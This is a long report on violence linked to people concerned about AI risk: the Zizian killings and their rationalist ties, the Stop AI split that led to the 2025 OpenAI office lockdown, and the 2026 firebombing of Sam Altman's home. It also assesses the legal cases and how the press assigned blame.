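| The same arrests | LaSota | Federal charge of having guns while a fugitive | Not guilty plea; in custody and representing herself |

Lind fired the shots that killed Borhanian, but prosecutors charged two other people over the death on the theory that the attackers provoked Lind into defending himself. California's felony murder rule can make people responsible for a death that results from a serious crime they commit. The case has been delayed because one of the two defendants was unfit to stand trial.

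Pennsylvania district attorney Tanner Rouse told reporters that "we don't have a smoking gun", according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He has a neighbor's doorbell recording of two people arriving and a voice saying "Mom", shell casings that match others from Zajko's home in Vermont, and a list she allegedly wrote of mistakes made in the killings. Rouse says he is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, but he doesn't know who was with her. Zajko maintains her innocence and has suggested in filings in Maryland that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. When Rouse announced the charges, he had not yet begun formal talks about bringing her from Maryland to Pennsylvania.

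The Vermont case has made little progress. In *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, Keays (2026) reported for the news site VTDigger that a hearing on September 28, 2026 was the first in more than a year. The hearing dealt with disputes over what evidence the government must give the defense.

Seven people were in jail in three states by February 2026, and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, another AP story. The Maryland trial was due to begin that month, but the court moved it to June after Zajko fired her lawyer. Blank then left jail on $15,000 bail, according to The Independent's *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out*. There is no sign that the June trial took place. The only account of what happened instead comes from Andy Ngo, who writes for The Post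 Millennial, a conservative site. He reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that LaSota's state case was abruptly suspended in August, as was Blank's.

That leaves LaSota facing the federal gun charge. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, covered the November hearing for The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, reports that LaSota's lawyer had estimated a federal guideline range of 15 to 21 months in prison if a jury convicted her. She had already spent about 20 months in custody. Ngo writes that on November 24 the judge refused to release her, calling her a flight risk and a danger.

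Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the killings, although the affair is named after her. She could finish her sentence without a court ever examining what, if anything, she had to do with the killings, or whether her ideas influenced anyone who carried them out.

### What the Zizians took from the rationalists

LaSota was much more closely tied to the rationalist community than a stranger who posts on its forum. She read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and she attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In 2017 she started recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet, whose members would live on boats.

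Others involved also had ties to the community. Bauckholt became interested in it after a CFAR event in 2019. The data scientist accused of killing Lind was once a follower of Yudkowsky, and dictated a long letter to him over a jail telephone to explain that he no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." Zajko seems to have become involved later, since she began talking to LaSota only in 2022.

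The Zizians also borrowed the idea of "heroic responsibility" from Yudkowsky's novel. It holds that a person who sees that something must be done has to make sure it happens, and that telling someone in authority isn't enough. Another borrowed idea was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it.

The most discussed idea the Zizians borrowed is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. It is a rival to causal decision theory, under which you should pick the act with the best consequences from now on. In timeless decision theory, you should choose as though you were deciding the result of your reasoning everywhere it occurs, including in the mind of someone who has already predicted your choice.

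Blackmail shows the difference. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 of damage. Once the threat has arrived, paying is the right choice under causal decision theory. But suppose he threatens only people he predicts will pay, and his predictions are 99% accurate. Someone with a policy of paying gets a threat 99% of the time and loses $99 on average. Someone with a policy of refusing gets a threat only when the blackmailer guesses wrong, 1% of the time, and loses $10 on average. A policy of refusing is therefore better, even though refusing looks foolish on the rare occasion when a threat comes.

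The Zizians took this to mean that they must resolutely oppose anything they saw as morally wrong, including ordinary social norms. That doesn't follow from the theory. Refusing works in the example only because the blackmailer predicts it and leaves refusers alone. If he sends the same threat to everybody, those who pay lose $100 and those who refuse lose $1,000, and timeless decision theory recommends paying. A landlord who sues every tenant in arrears is like the second blackmailer, except that he is also owed the money. The theory also doesn't settle whether rent is a form of blackmail, so the Zizians had to make that sort of judgment themselves.

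The Zizians did borrow from rationalist writing, but only vocabulary and half of an argument. A reader who understood the other half would have found no reason in decision theory to escalate a quarrel over rent.

### The break with the community

Well before the violence, CFAR cofounder Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and her behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

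LaSota and her friends also accused CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money, and ignoring animals in the effort to make AI friendly to humans. In 2019 LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested at a CFAR event in Occidental, California, some of them in robes and masks. A 911 call led police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters were armed, and a SWAT team evacuated the site. The protesters accused CFAR employees of making a false report to the police. The anonymous post that named the Zizians and called them a cult came after the protest.

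Rationalists excluded LaSota and warned each other about her years before reporters took an interest, so their rejection of her wasn't a response to bad press. Their record isn't spotless, since a committee let her in over Salamon's objection. Exclusion may also have made things worse, because people who had lost contact with the wider community had fewer friends left to tell them that a plan was mad. Still, CFAR could hardly have kept inviting someone who frightened its staff.

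Some people left the circle without hurting anyone. One of the four people arrested in 2019 told Rolling Stone about breaking contact with the Zizians before the attack on Lind, and no report links this person to the killings.

### Their other beliefs

The Zizians described themselves as "vegan anarchotranshumanists". They regarded eating meat as a severe moral crime and wanted to protect all sentient life from threats including AI. LaSota wrote that trans women had minds uniquely suited to AI safety research, but she quarreled with AI safety organizations, partly because she thought their idea of a good outcome left out animals, whom she saw as most of the victims.

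LaSota developed a largely original theory of psychology. She held that the two hemispheres of the brain can have different values and genders, and that one can be good while the other is evil. Her circle also practiced "unihemispheric sleep", a form of sleep deprivation in which one half of the brain supposedly sleeps while the other stays awake. They believed it could free the mind from its ordinary limits. A member died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota replied in a blog post that the member had done it wrong.

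The sleep deprivation probably deserves more attention than it gets. A group whose members cut off friends and family, go without sleep and treat their ordinary scruples as an obstacle could become dangerous in pursuit of almost any cause.

### How outlets framed the story

The Guardian ran its long account in March 2025 under a headline beginning "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future." The New York Times headline that July was "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started." Futurism also put AI in its headline. These are defensible as descriptions of what LaSota set out to do in the Bay Area. But the word "then" in the Times headline can lead readers to connect the killings to the wish to save the world, and the headline skips the years in which she fell out with the people who shared that wish. The Wall Street Journal included the break in its headline, which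 began "A Silicon Valley Intellectual Society Kicked Them Out."

Other outlets emphasized different parts of the story. A February 2025 headline in The Independent referred to "a cultish group of radical vegans". The AP's standard description, which also appears in ABC7 Los Angeles and several other outlets, is that the Zizians "appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence." AI comes last in that list, and "appear" is a sensible hedge because these people deny being a group. The AP's list is the fairest short description, though it omits anarchism, the beliefs about brain hemispheres, and the rationalist community, where these people met.

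In August 2025 the New York Times published a feature on the rationalists that, according to the local news site SFist, never mentions the Zizians. This seems a real omission, because six deaths are relevant to a portrait of the community the group came from, even if they are weak evidence about most of its members. But the omission is hard to read as an attempt to protect the rationalists, because the Times had published its long feature on LaSota only a month before.

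Some coverage focused on gender identity instead. Most of the Zizians are transgender or nonbinary, and the headlines on Ngo's articles call LaSota a "trans cult leader" and a "trans death cult leader". Ngo refers to her as a man and describes the Zizians as an extremist transgender group. He counts eight deaths, while the AP and WHYY count six.

Gender belongs in an account of the Zizians because LaSota built it into her theory of the brain and her complaints about CFAR. But Ngo's framing encourages readers to blame trans people in general, by the same reasoning that leads others to blame people who worry about AI. Both emphasize a trait that the Zizians share with a very large number of peaceful people. Anyone who finds it absurd to blame trans people or vegans for the killings needs further evidence before blaming AI safety researchers.

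### The victims and the motives

Two of the six dead belonged to LaSota's circle. The others were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, none of whom developed AI. No prosecutor has accused a Zizian of attacking a lab, a chip factory or an AI researcher. The only organization close to AI safety that the Zizians are known to have confronted is CFAR, which they accused of betraying its mission.

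The motives in the public record are mostly personal and legal. Lind was suing over unpaid rent in 2022 and was about to testify in 2025. Rouse describes a daughter estranged from her parents. The Vermont shooting happened during a traffic stop of two armed people who had been under surveillance for days. In her court filings, Zajko explains that shooting in terms of tyranny and official impunity. She claims the authorities arrested her to stop her from clearing Youngblut.

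This is strong evidence against the idea that the Zizians killed people to prevent an AI catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against the subtler claim that habits they learned among the rationalists made them more willing to fight over other things.

### The best case for a link

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, made the subtler argument in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, which asked why the rationalist community has produced so many cults. The newsletter writer Max Read has made a similar argument. Neither argument assumes that concerns about AI motivated the killings.

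Yudkowsky's early essays draw people in with the hope that they can learn to think far better than those around them, and the suggestion that the fate of humanity may depend on someone doing so. A newcomer who takes this to heart learns to distrust conventional opinion and to follow an argument even when its conclusion is strange. Most people are crudely protected against bad arguments because they won't act on a conclusion that sounds crazy. Someone who has trained that reflex away has to get every step of an argument right, and will sometimes fail.

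High stakes make the failures worse. To someone who thinks everyone may die, rent, sleep and a friend's hurt feelings can seem trivial. If she also believes she is one of the few people who can prevent it, she may treat anyone in her way as a threat to the world. Salamon herself has compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Some rationalists live with their colleagues and closest friends, which adds to the danger because they have few outsiders to consult and can lose their homes and jobs if they leave the group.

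Brennan's main evidence is that there have been other groups like the Zizians. The essay also discusses Leverage Research, an organization whose staff spent long hours examining one another's psychology, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Scholars often call such groups "high-demand" because they take up most of a member's time and relationships and expect members to reinterpret their whole lives in the group's terms. One such group could be bad luck, but several in a community of this size suggest that something about the community produces them.

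This is a good argument, and it is more credible coming from Brennan, a rationalist who had good reason to prefer a more flattering explanation. Readers of Andreessen's 2023 remarks about cults and violence may even think he predicted the Zizians, although three of the six deaths had already happened when he wrote.

LaSota's followers may have been vulnerable before they encountered rationalist ideas. A community that promises clever, lonely young people a purpose will attract many who would have been vulnerable to some other intense group. A CFAR employee said LaSota recruited people who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". If that vulnerability is the main explanation, the community was only where LaSota found them, and its ideas didn't make anyone more susceptible. Testing this would require a comparison with similar people who joined, say, a meditation movement or a radical political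 group, but no such comparison seems to exist.

The argument also explains high-demand groups better than it explains killings. Neither Leverage nor Black Lotus killed anyone. As evidence about the danger rationalists pose, the six deaths are closer to one case than to six, because they come from one circle of people who knew each other, and two of them followed from a single dispute with a landlord.

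Brennan and Read worry mostly about a way of living that technical safety research doesn't require. If their argument is right, it gives rationalist organizations good reason to watch for charismatic leaders and to encourage members to keep friends and jobs outside the community, but it doesn't give a lab any reason to avoid a university researcher who tests whether language models deceive their users. Of the factors they describe, the only one she might share with the Zizians is the belief in very high stakes, which many executives at the labs also hold.

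Letters, messages or testimony from the criminal cases could still show that some of the accused connected the killings to AI, or to what they thought decision theory required of them. The January 2027 trial over the attack on Lind will probably be the first chance to hear such evidence.

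## Stop AI and the 2025 lockdown at OpenAI

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside because Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, might be planning to hurt them. There is no report that he came or that anyone at OpenAI was harmed. The episode was far less violent than the Zizian killings, but it was more closely connected to AI safety because Kirchner's quarrel with OpenAI was about AI.

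### What Stop AI allows its members to do

PauseAI asks for a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, while Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Stop AI grew out of "No AGI", a name Kirchner used for protests against artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). PauseAI US organized one No AGI protest with him outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

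The two groups also disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. It rejects signs with words or images that could seem threatening, such as blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. It described these rules in a statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the first report of the lockdown.

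Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence rules out hurting people but allows members to block a building and go to jail for it. Its organizers consulted Gene Sharp's 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, which lists tactics including sit-ins and "seeking imprisonment". Members blocked OpenAI's doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025. On February 22, 2025, Kirchner's cofounder Guido Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles and sat down in front with others. The offices were closed that day, a Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

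Prosecutors brought misdemeanor charges against Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher. All three admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to publicize their cause. Kaufmyn went to trial first. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer would argue necessity, a defense for people who break a law to prevent a greater harm. A jury rejected the necessity defense and convicted her in June 2026.

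She had sat in front of a chained door and refused a police offer to continue the protest from the sidewalk. Her convictions include "refusal to disperse at a riot", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, although that charge sounds like street fighting. She went to jail in August, for seven days according to IBTimes UK and fourteen according to ynet's Hebrew report *The First in the World* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether AI could cause human extinction, because a necessity defense usually also fails if the danger wasn't immediate or the defendant had a lawful alternative.

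### The split inside the group

Stop AI was very small, and KQED describes it as mostly people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Its membership is not always clear. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and Stop AI says it removed him. He began his hunger strike outside Anthropic the following month, yet Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* attributes such strikes to Stop AI's organizers. In 2026, Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group.

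On October 28, 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. At a planning meeting on November 16, Kirchner argued with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Hall says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion.

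Hall says Kirchner was apologetic the next morning, but also told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall and Kaufmyn say members then called the San Francisco police, and nothing came of it. For the next few days the group dealt with Kirchner privately. Members were in contact with him as late as Thursday evening, and later said they had not thought he was an immediate threat or had a weapon.

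### The day of the lockdown

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The defendants in the blockade case had a hearing that day, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing for Techdirt, found a press release inviting reporters to meet them outside the courthouse at 8 a.m. Kirchner missed the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members of Stop AI found his apartment unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone but taken his bicycle. The members contacted the police again and warned the major AI companies.

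Just before 11 a.m., police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED found an archived police radio recording that included the suspect's name and a report that he might have bought weapons to use at OpenAI locations. OpenAI's communications staff told employees that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them, and sent them photographs of him. The company also told employees to remove their badges when they left and not to wear its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

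Stop AI named Kirchner the next day in a public statement that described the alleged assault and said the group had expelled him.

| Claim | Who made it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner hit Hall | Hall | Alleged; Hall has a hospital discharge form, and there is no report of a charge |
| Kirchner gave up on nonviolence | Hall and Stop AI | Alleged; Kirchner has not given his side |
| Kirchner threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI | Callers to the police, according to Goldman | Never established |
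| Kirchner bought weapons | Police radio, as a possibility | Never established |
| Kirchner missed a court hearing | The court | Established; the judge issued a warrant |

The callers who reported the threat may have been members of Stop AI, since Kirchner's associates made several 911 calls. If so, the police, OpenAI and the press may all have been relying on the fears of the same few people. But Stop AI said in a statement that it was "unaware of any specific threat". The public record doesn't show whether someone outside the group called, a frightened caller overstated what Kirchner had said, or Stop AI worded its statement too cautiously.

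The weapons claim also became stronger as it was repeated. Stop AI said that Kirchner wanted money and that Hall, the man he hit, feared he might use a weapon on AI company employees. The newsletter Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reported this as the group saying that Hall had stopped him "from trying to buy weapons". In early December police warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous, though his friends thought he was probably camping. Futurism's headline, *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, omitted the "could".

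Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, and no later sighting has been reported. At a livestreamed press conference outside City Hall, an hour before she was due at her trial, Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch.

### Where the press placed Stop AI

WIRED's first report was careful not to name Kirchner and described him as someone previously associated with Stop AI. Other outlets were less careful. Gizchina's *Anti-AI extremists' violent threats force OpenAI to lock San Francisco office* (2025) refers to several extremists, although the case involved one missing man. Politico's headline, listed in the encyclopedia article *Stop AI*, called Stop AI "the 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate". It is fair to place the group at the edge, although "unhinged" is unkind.

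In the Techdirt essay *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Weiss-Blatt blamed the wider field. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal also treated Kirchner as part of something larger. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), the newspaper wrote that some activists would stop an AI apocalypse "by any means necessary". Its first example was an unknown person who fired at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers." Nothing in that note suggests a fear of extinction, and people oppose data centers for many reasons, including their electricity use.

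The Hebrew site ynet retold the Journal's story in Kahan (2026), *AI Resistance Leader Vanishes and the Activists Prepare for War*. A photo caption claims that Kirchner's friends were setting out for all-out war, but the article reports that those friends had warned the police about him.

Stop AI was also a poor representative of AI safety, since it spent much of its time attacking the rest of the field. Transformer reports that in February 2025 one of its protesters took the stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who also warns about the technology. One of Stop AI's best-known supporters was Emile Torres, a harsh critic of effective altruism who had warned that people worried about AI might start discussing targeted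 killings. Torres denounced Kirchner after the lockdown. It would be silly to blame Kirchner's actions on Torres, or on the people Torres criticizes.

Stop AI still has ties to the AI safety field. Its founders met through PauseAI, and its members cite the same scientists as other AI safety advocates. After the lockdown, some researchers also supported Kaufmyn, who had blocked a door and had helped raise the alarm about Kirchner. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified in her defense. David Krueger, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, spoke at her press conference and urged people to take nonviolent direct action.

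### How PauseAI and others responded

PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence, and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. It also voluntarily disclosed the 2024 joint protest. It objected to being grouped under the label "anti-AI", and Transformer updated its guide to say that not all the groups it covers oppose every form of AI.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of the WIRED report criticized Stop AI's statement, which ended by telling Kirchner that "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from," followed by "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader thought the slogan badly inappropriate when hundreds of people had just feared for their safety, and said that Kirchner must never work on AI issues again. Another took the message to mean only that he had not yet hurt anyone, although he had allegedly sent Hall to the hospital. The message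 makes more sense as an attempt to persuade a missing man not to do something terrible, but the slogan doesn't serve that purpose.

### Was anyone else responsible?

Stop AI's warning is the best evidence that it did not tolerate violence. The group reported its own cofounder to the police and to the companies it was trying to shut down, before there was any attack to condemn. This brought the group terrible publicity and could have led to a confrontation between armed officers and a friend. Hall had also refused to give Kirchner the money, and was allegedly beaten for it. Stop AI says that the man accused of the April 2026 attack later asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and was told firmly that it would.

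Stop AI could be blamed for acting too slowly. Five days passed between the alleged assault and the warning to the companies, and there had been earlier signs. Kirchner had said in a press release that life would be "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries. A colleague sometimes urged him to calm down, and an adviser to the group later wrote about feeling responsible for not seeing the danger. These facts could support a charge of carelessness against a few people who knew him well, but not against a researcher who had never met him. Even that charge is weaker if the people who knew him called the police on the Monday, as they say they did.

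PauseAI has an even stronger defense, because Holly Elmore had expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter over lawbreaking well before anyone suspected either of violence. Critics can't consistently demand that groups expel their extremists and also blame PauseAI because expulsion may have pushed Kirchner toward people with fewer restraints.

A clearer example of violent rhetoric came from elsewhere in the field. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a podcast host, as its director of public engagement. Transformer reported that the center quickly parted ways with him after it came out that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to AI risk. Nobody has connected his remark to Kirchner, but critics can fairly point out that a respected nonprofit hired Sherman.

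The evidence that belief in extinction contributed to what Kirchner allegedly did is stronger than any similar evidence in the Zizian case. Friends say he often talked about AI killing his sister. But he had also just lost an argument about the direction of a group he had founded, and he faced a criminal trial. Without his own account, it is hard to know how much each of these mattered.

### Does the case show that members are dangerous?

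About 20 members of Stop AI came to Kaufmyn's press conference. If that was roughly the whole group, one alleged threat is a very high rate. But people are calculating a rate for Stop AI only because of Kirchner, and the rate among everyone who worries about extinction from AI would be tiny. Threats are also much more common than attacks in any population, and Kirchner is accused of threatening OpenAI, not attacking it, so either rate should be compared with the rate of threats in other groups.

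There is still good reason to expect more risk from Stop AI than from PauseAI, because Stop AI's founders found lawful protest too timid. Security staff can reasonably watch a group that chains the lab's doors, but that gives the lab no reason to avoid Russell, let alone a researcher with no connection to the group.

Most people in the field seem reluctant to go even as far as Stop AI did. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), a December 2026 article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. It opens with a 22-year-old risking his own health on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

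Reichstadter shared Kirchner's fear of extinction, cofounded the same group and has a longer history of protests that break the law. In May 2026 he spent almost a week on top of a bridge in Washington, protesting both AI development and the war with Iran. Fox News covered the protest under the headline *Anti-war protester hauled down from 168-foot DC bridge after 6-day stunt* (2026), which mentions only the war. There is no report that Reichstadter has threatened to hurt anyone, so the two men's shared beliefs alone can't explain what Kirchner is accused of.

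## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and who was blamed

Early on April 10, 2026, less than five months after the lockdown at OpenAI, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. Soon afterward, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty in state court, and no verdict has been reported. This case gives critics of AI safety better evidence than the other three because prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama wrote a document in which he both discussed human extinction from AI and admitted trying to kill Altman.

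### What prosecutors allege

The most detailed public account comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the federal charges. Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, writes that at 3:37 a.m. cameras recorded Moreno-Gama throwing the device at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found incendiary devices and a three-part document on him.

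The first part was titled "Your Last Warning" and had Moreno-Gama's name on it. In it he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He also wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. The title of the second part referred to "our impending extinction". The third part was a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign from the divine to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a version of all three parts to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

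Villalobos wrote the affidavit to justify an arrest and left out whatever she didn't need for that. She summarizes the second part of Moreno-Gama's document, on extinction, in one sentence, and doesn't say whose arguments he used or whether he mentioned PauseAI, Yudkowsky or anyone else in the field. People who blamed particular writers or groups for the attack could not have relied on the affidavit for the connection.

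The authorities believe the suspect planned the attack. They said he had traveled from Texas intending to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Matt Cobo, who was running the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "not spontaneous", The Indian Express reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*.

Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report, based on police records, that Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6. Two days later, a young woman phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities haven't explained, and returned to the hotel the next day. There is no report that police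 have identified the woman. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative might make such a request. But if she did help him and turned out to be an organizer for a protest group, that group would bear much more responsibility.

Some reports counted gunfire near Altman's home on April 12 as a second attack on him, but OpenAI said it was unrelated. Moreno-Gama was already in custody, so he can't have fired the shots. A housekeeper found a gun that day in a hotel room registered to him, but nobody has reported a connection between that gun and the shots. Anyone using the gunfire as evidence of a campaign by people afraid of AI would first have to show who fired and why.

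### The plea and the defense's account

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5, according to ABC News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. If convicted, he faces 19 years to life in prison. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "clearly overcharged" and a property crime at best, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She accused prosecutors of exploiting a mentally ill young man to win a billionaire's support. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins responded that she would act the same way for any San Franciscan.

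Attempted murder requires an intent to kill. Ward's point that nobody was hurt doesn't defeat the charge, because an attack that only scorches a gate can still be made with that intent. The document is the obvious evidence of intent toward Altman. It is weaker evidence for the second count, since none of the passages Villalobos quotes mentions a guard. By May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

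The defense's main argument is about Moreno-Gama's mental health. Soon after the attack, his parents said that he had never harmed anyone, that he had recently developed mental health problems, and that they had been trying to get him treatment. Ward said he was autistic and in an acute mental health crisis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July she was describing his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial and may have the charges dismissed. Ward said the defense was not pursuing diversion for the time being.

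Jenkins had said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental health issues. She said Moreno-Gama "understood what he believed his mission to be" and worked diligently to carry it out, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. She said this before the judge granted a mental health evaluation in May and before the court heard about the diagnosis, so her statement is a poor guide to the current evidence. Signs of planning don't settle the question either, because a delusional person can still book a hotel room and travel a thousand miles. A sense of mission might be expected in either a delusional person or a fanatic.

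### The two cases as of December 2026

The state court scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. There is no report of its outcome.

Even less has been reported about the federal case, in which Moreno-Gama faces one charge of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, and Villalobos mentions no gun in the affidavit. A magistrate judge kept Moreno-Gama in custody and set a hearing for May 12. Nobody has reported a federal plea or any later development in the case.

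Federal prosecutors were more careful than the people who have called the attack terrorism. In the press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The published extracts don't clearly show this, since they contain threats against executives and an appeal to others to join him, but no demand on the government.

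A conviction wouldn't necessarily settle whether warnings about AI influenced the defendant. A jury can find that he intended to kill without deciding why, and prosecutors don't have to prove where he got his ideas. Proof of psychosis wouldn't rule out that influence either. The document and his earlier messages would be better evidence than the verdict.

### His ties to PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, one of the two protest groups whose forums Moreno-Gama had joined, says he posted 34 messages on its Discord server, which is open to anyone. It flagged one message as ambiguous and says he had no role in the group, but some critics described him as an active member with several roles.

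PauseAI based its description on its server records and its knowledge of who organizes its work. It has an interest in making the connection look small, but other people on the open server can read the messages too, so a false count would be risky. The count is also low, since a talkative person could post 34 messages in an evening.

The critics' description also starts from his presence on the server, and the disagreement over "roles" may come from how Discord uses the word. A Discord role is a tag attached to a username. Some roles grant powers, such as deleting other people's messages, but many are labels that users pick from a menu to show which country they live in or which announcements they want to receive. A new member could pick several within minutes. If the critics meant these labels, they and PauseAI are describing the same Discord account, but readers who don't use Discord will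 think he had responsibilities in the group.

"Member" is just as vague, since a definition loose enough to include Moreno-Gama also includes journalists and hostile visitors who have posted on the server. His connection was real, but it consisted of posting on a public forum. It was much weaker than Kirchner's tie to Stop AI, which Kirchner cofounded, or LaSota's to the rationalists she lived among.

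Ward has described her client as more of an activist than PauseAI does. She said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to The Washington Times' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Looking like a peaceful campaigner helps his defense, while PauseAI benefits if he seems to have had little connection to it. Both descriptions could be true, because a person can campaign online without belonging to a group.

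He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned. The question looks sinister now, but at the time it could have come from a man considering violence, a newcomer checking the rules, or someone trying to trap the group into saying something embarrassing. Stop AI had particular reason to be alert after Kirchner's disappearance, and a moderator could have asked him what he had in mind. It is less clear what the police could have done about a question from a stranger who had threatened nobody. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes, which counts in the group's favor because the answer came before the attack drew reporters' attention.

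### Who was blamed

Fortune published an Associated Press article by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a headline that called Moreno-Gama an "AI doomer". The reporters themselves wrote that he was "opposed to artificial intelligence" and described his writing about extinction. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks AI may well kill everyone, so the headline put him in the same category as many professors. The label fit his apparent beliefs, but it also suggests a type of person, and readers who learn the word from a story about a firebombing will probably associate it with violence.

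Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, and Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, were among those who connected the attack with the way people warn about AI. Both had reasons to be angry, since someone had allegedly tried to kill the head of Lehane's company and threatened to burn its offices with people inside. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in how seriously lawmakers take its critics, and Krishnan works for a government that those critics are lobbying. These interests are a reason to ask what evidence the two men had beyond the attacker's apparent agreement with the people they were criticizing, but they don't show that either man was wrong.

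Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most developed version of the charge, claiming that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers". She had already blamed such rhetoric after the OpenAI lockdown, so the attack on Altman's home could seem to confirm her prediction. On her account, a reader who believes that everyone he loves will die soon, and that a few identifiable companies are to blame, may turn to violence without anyone urging him to.

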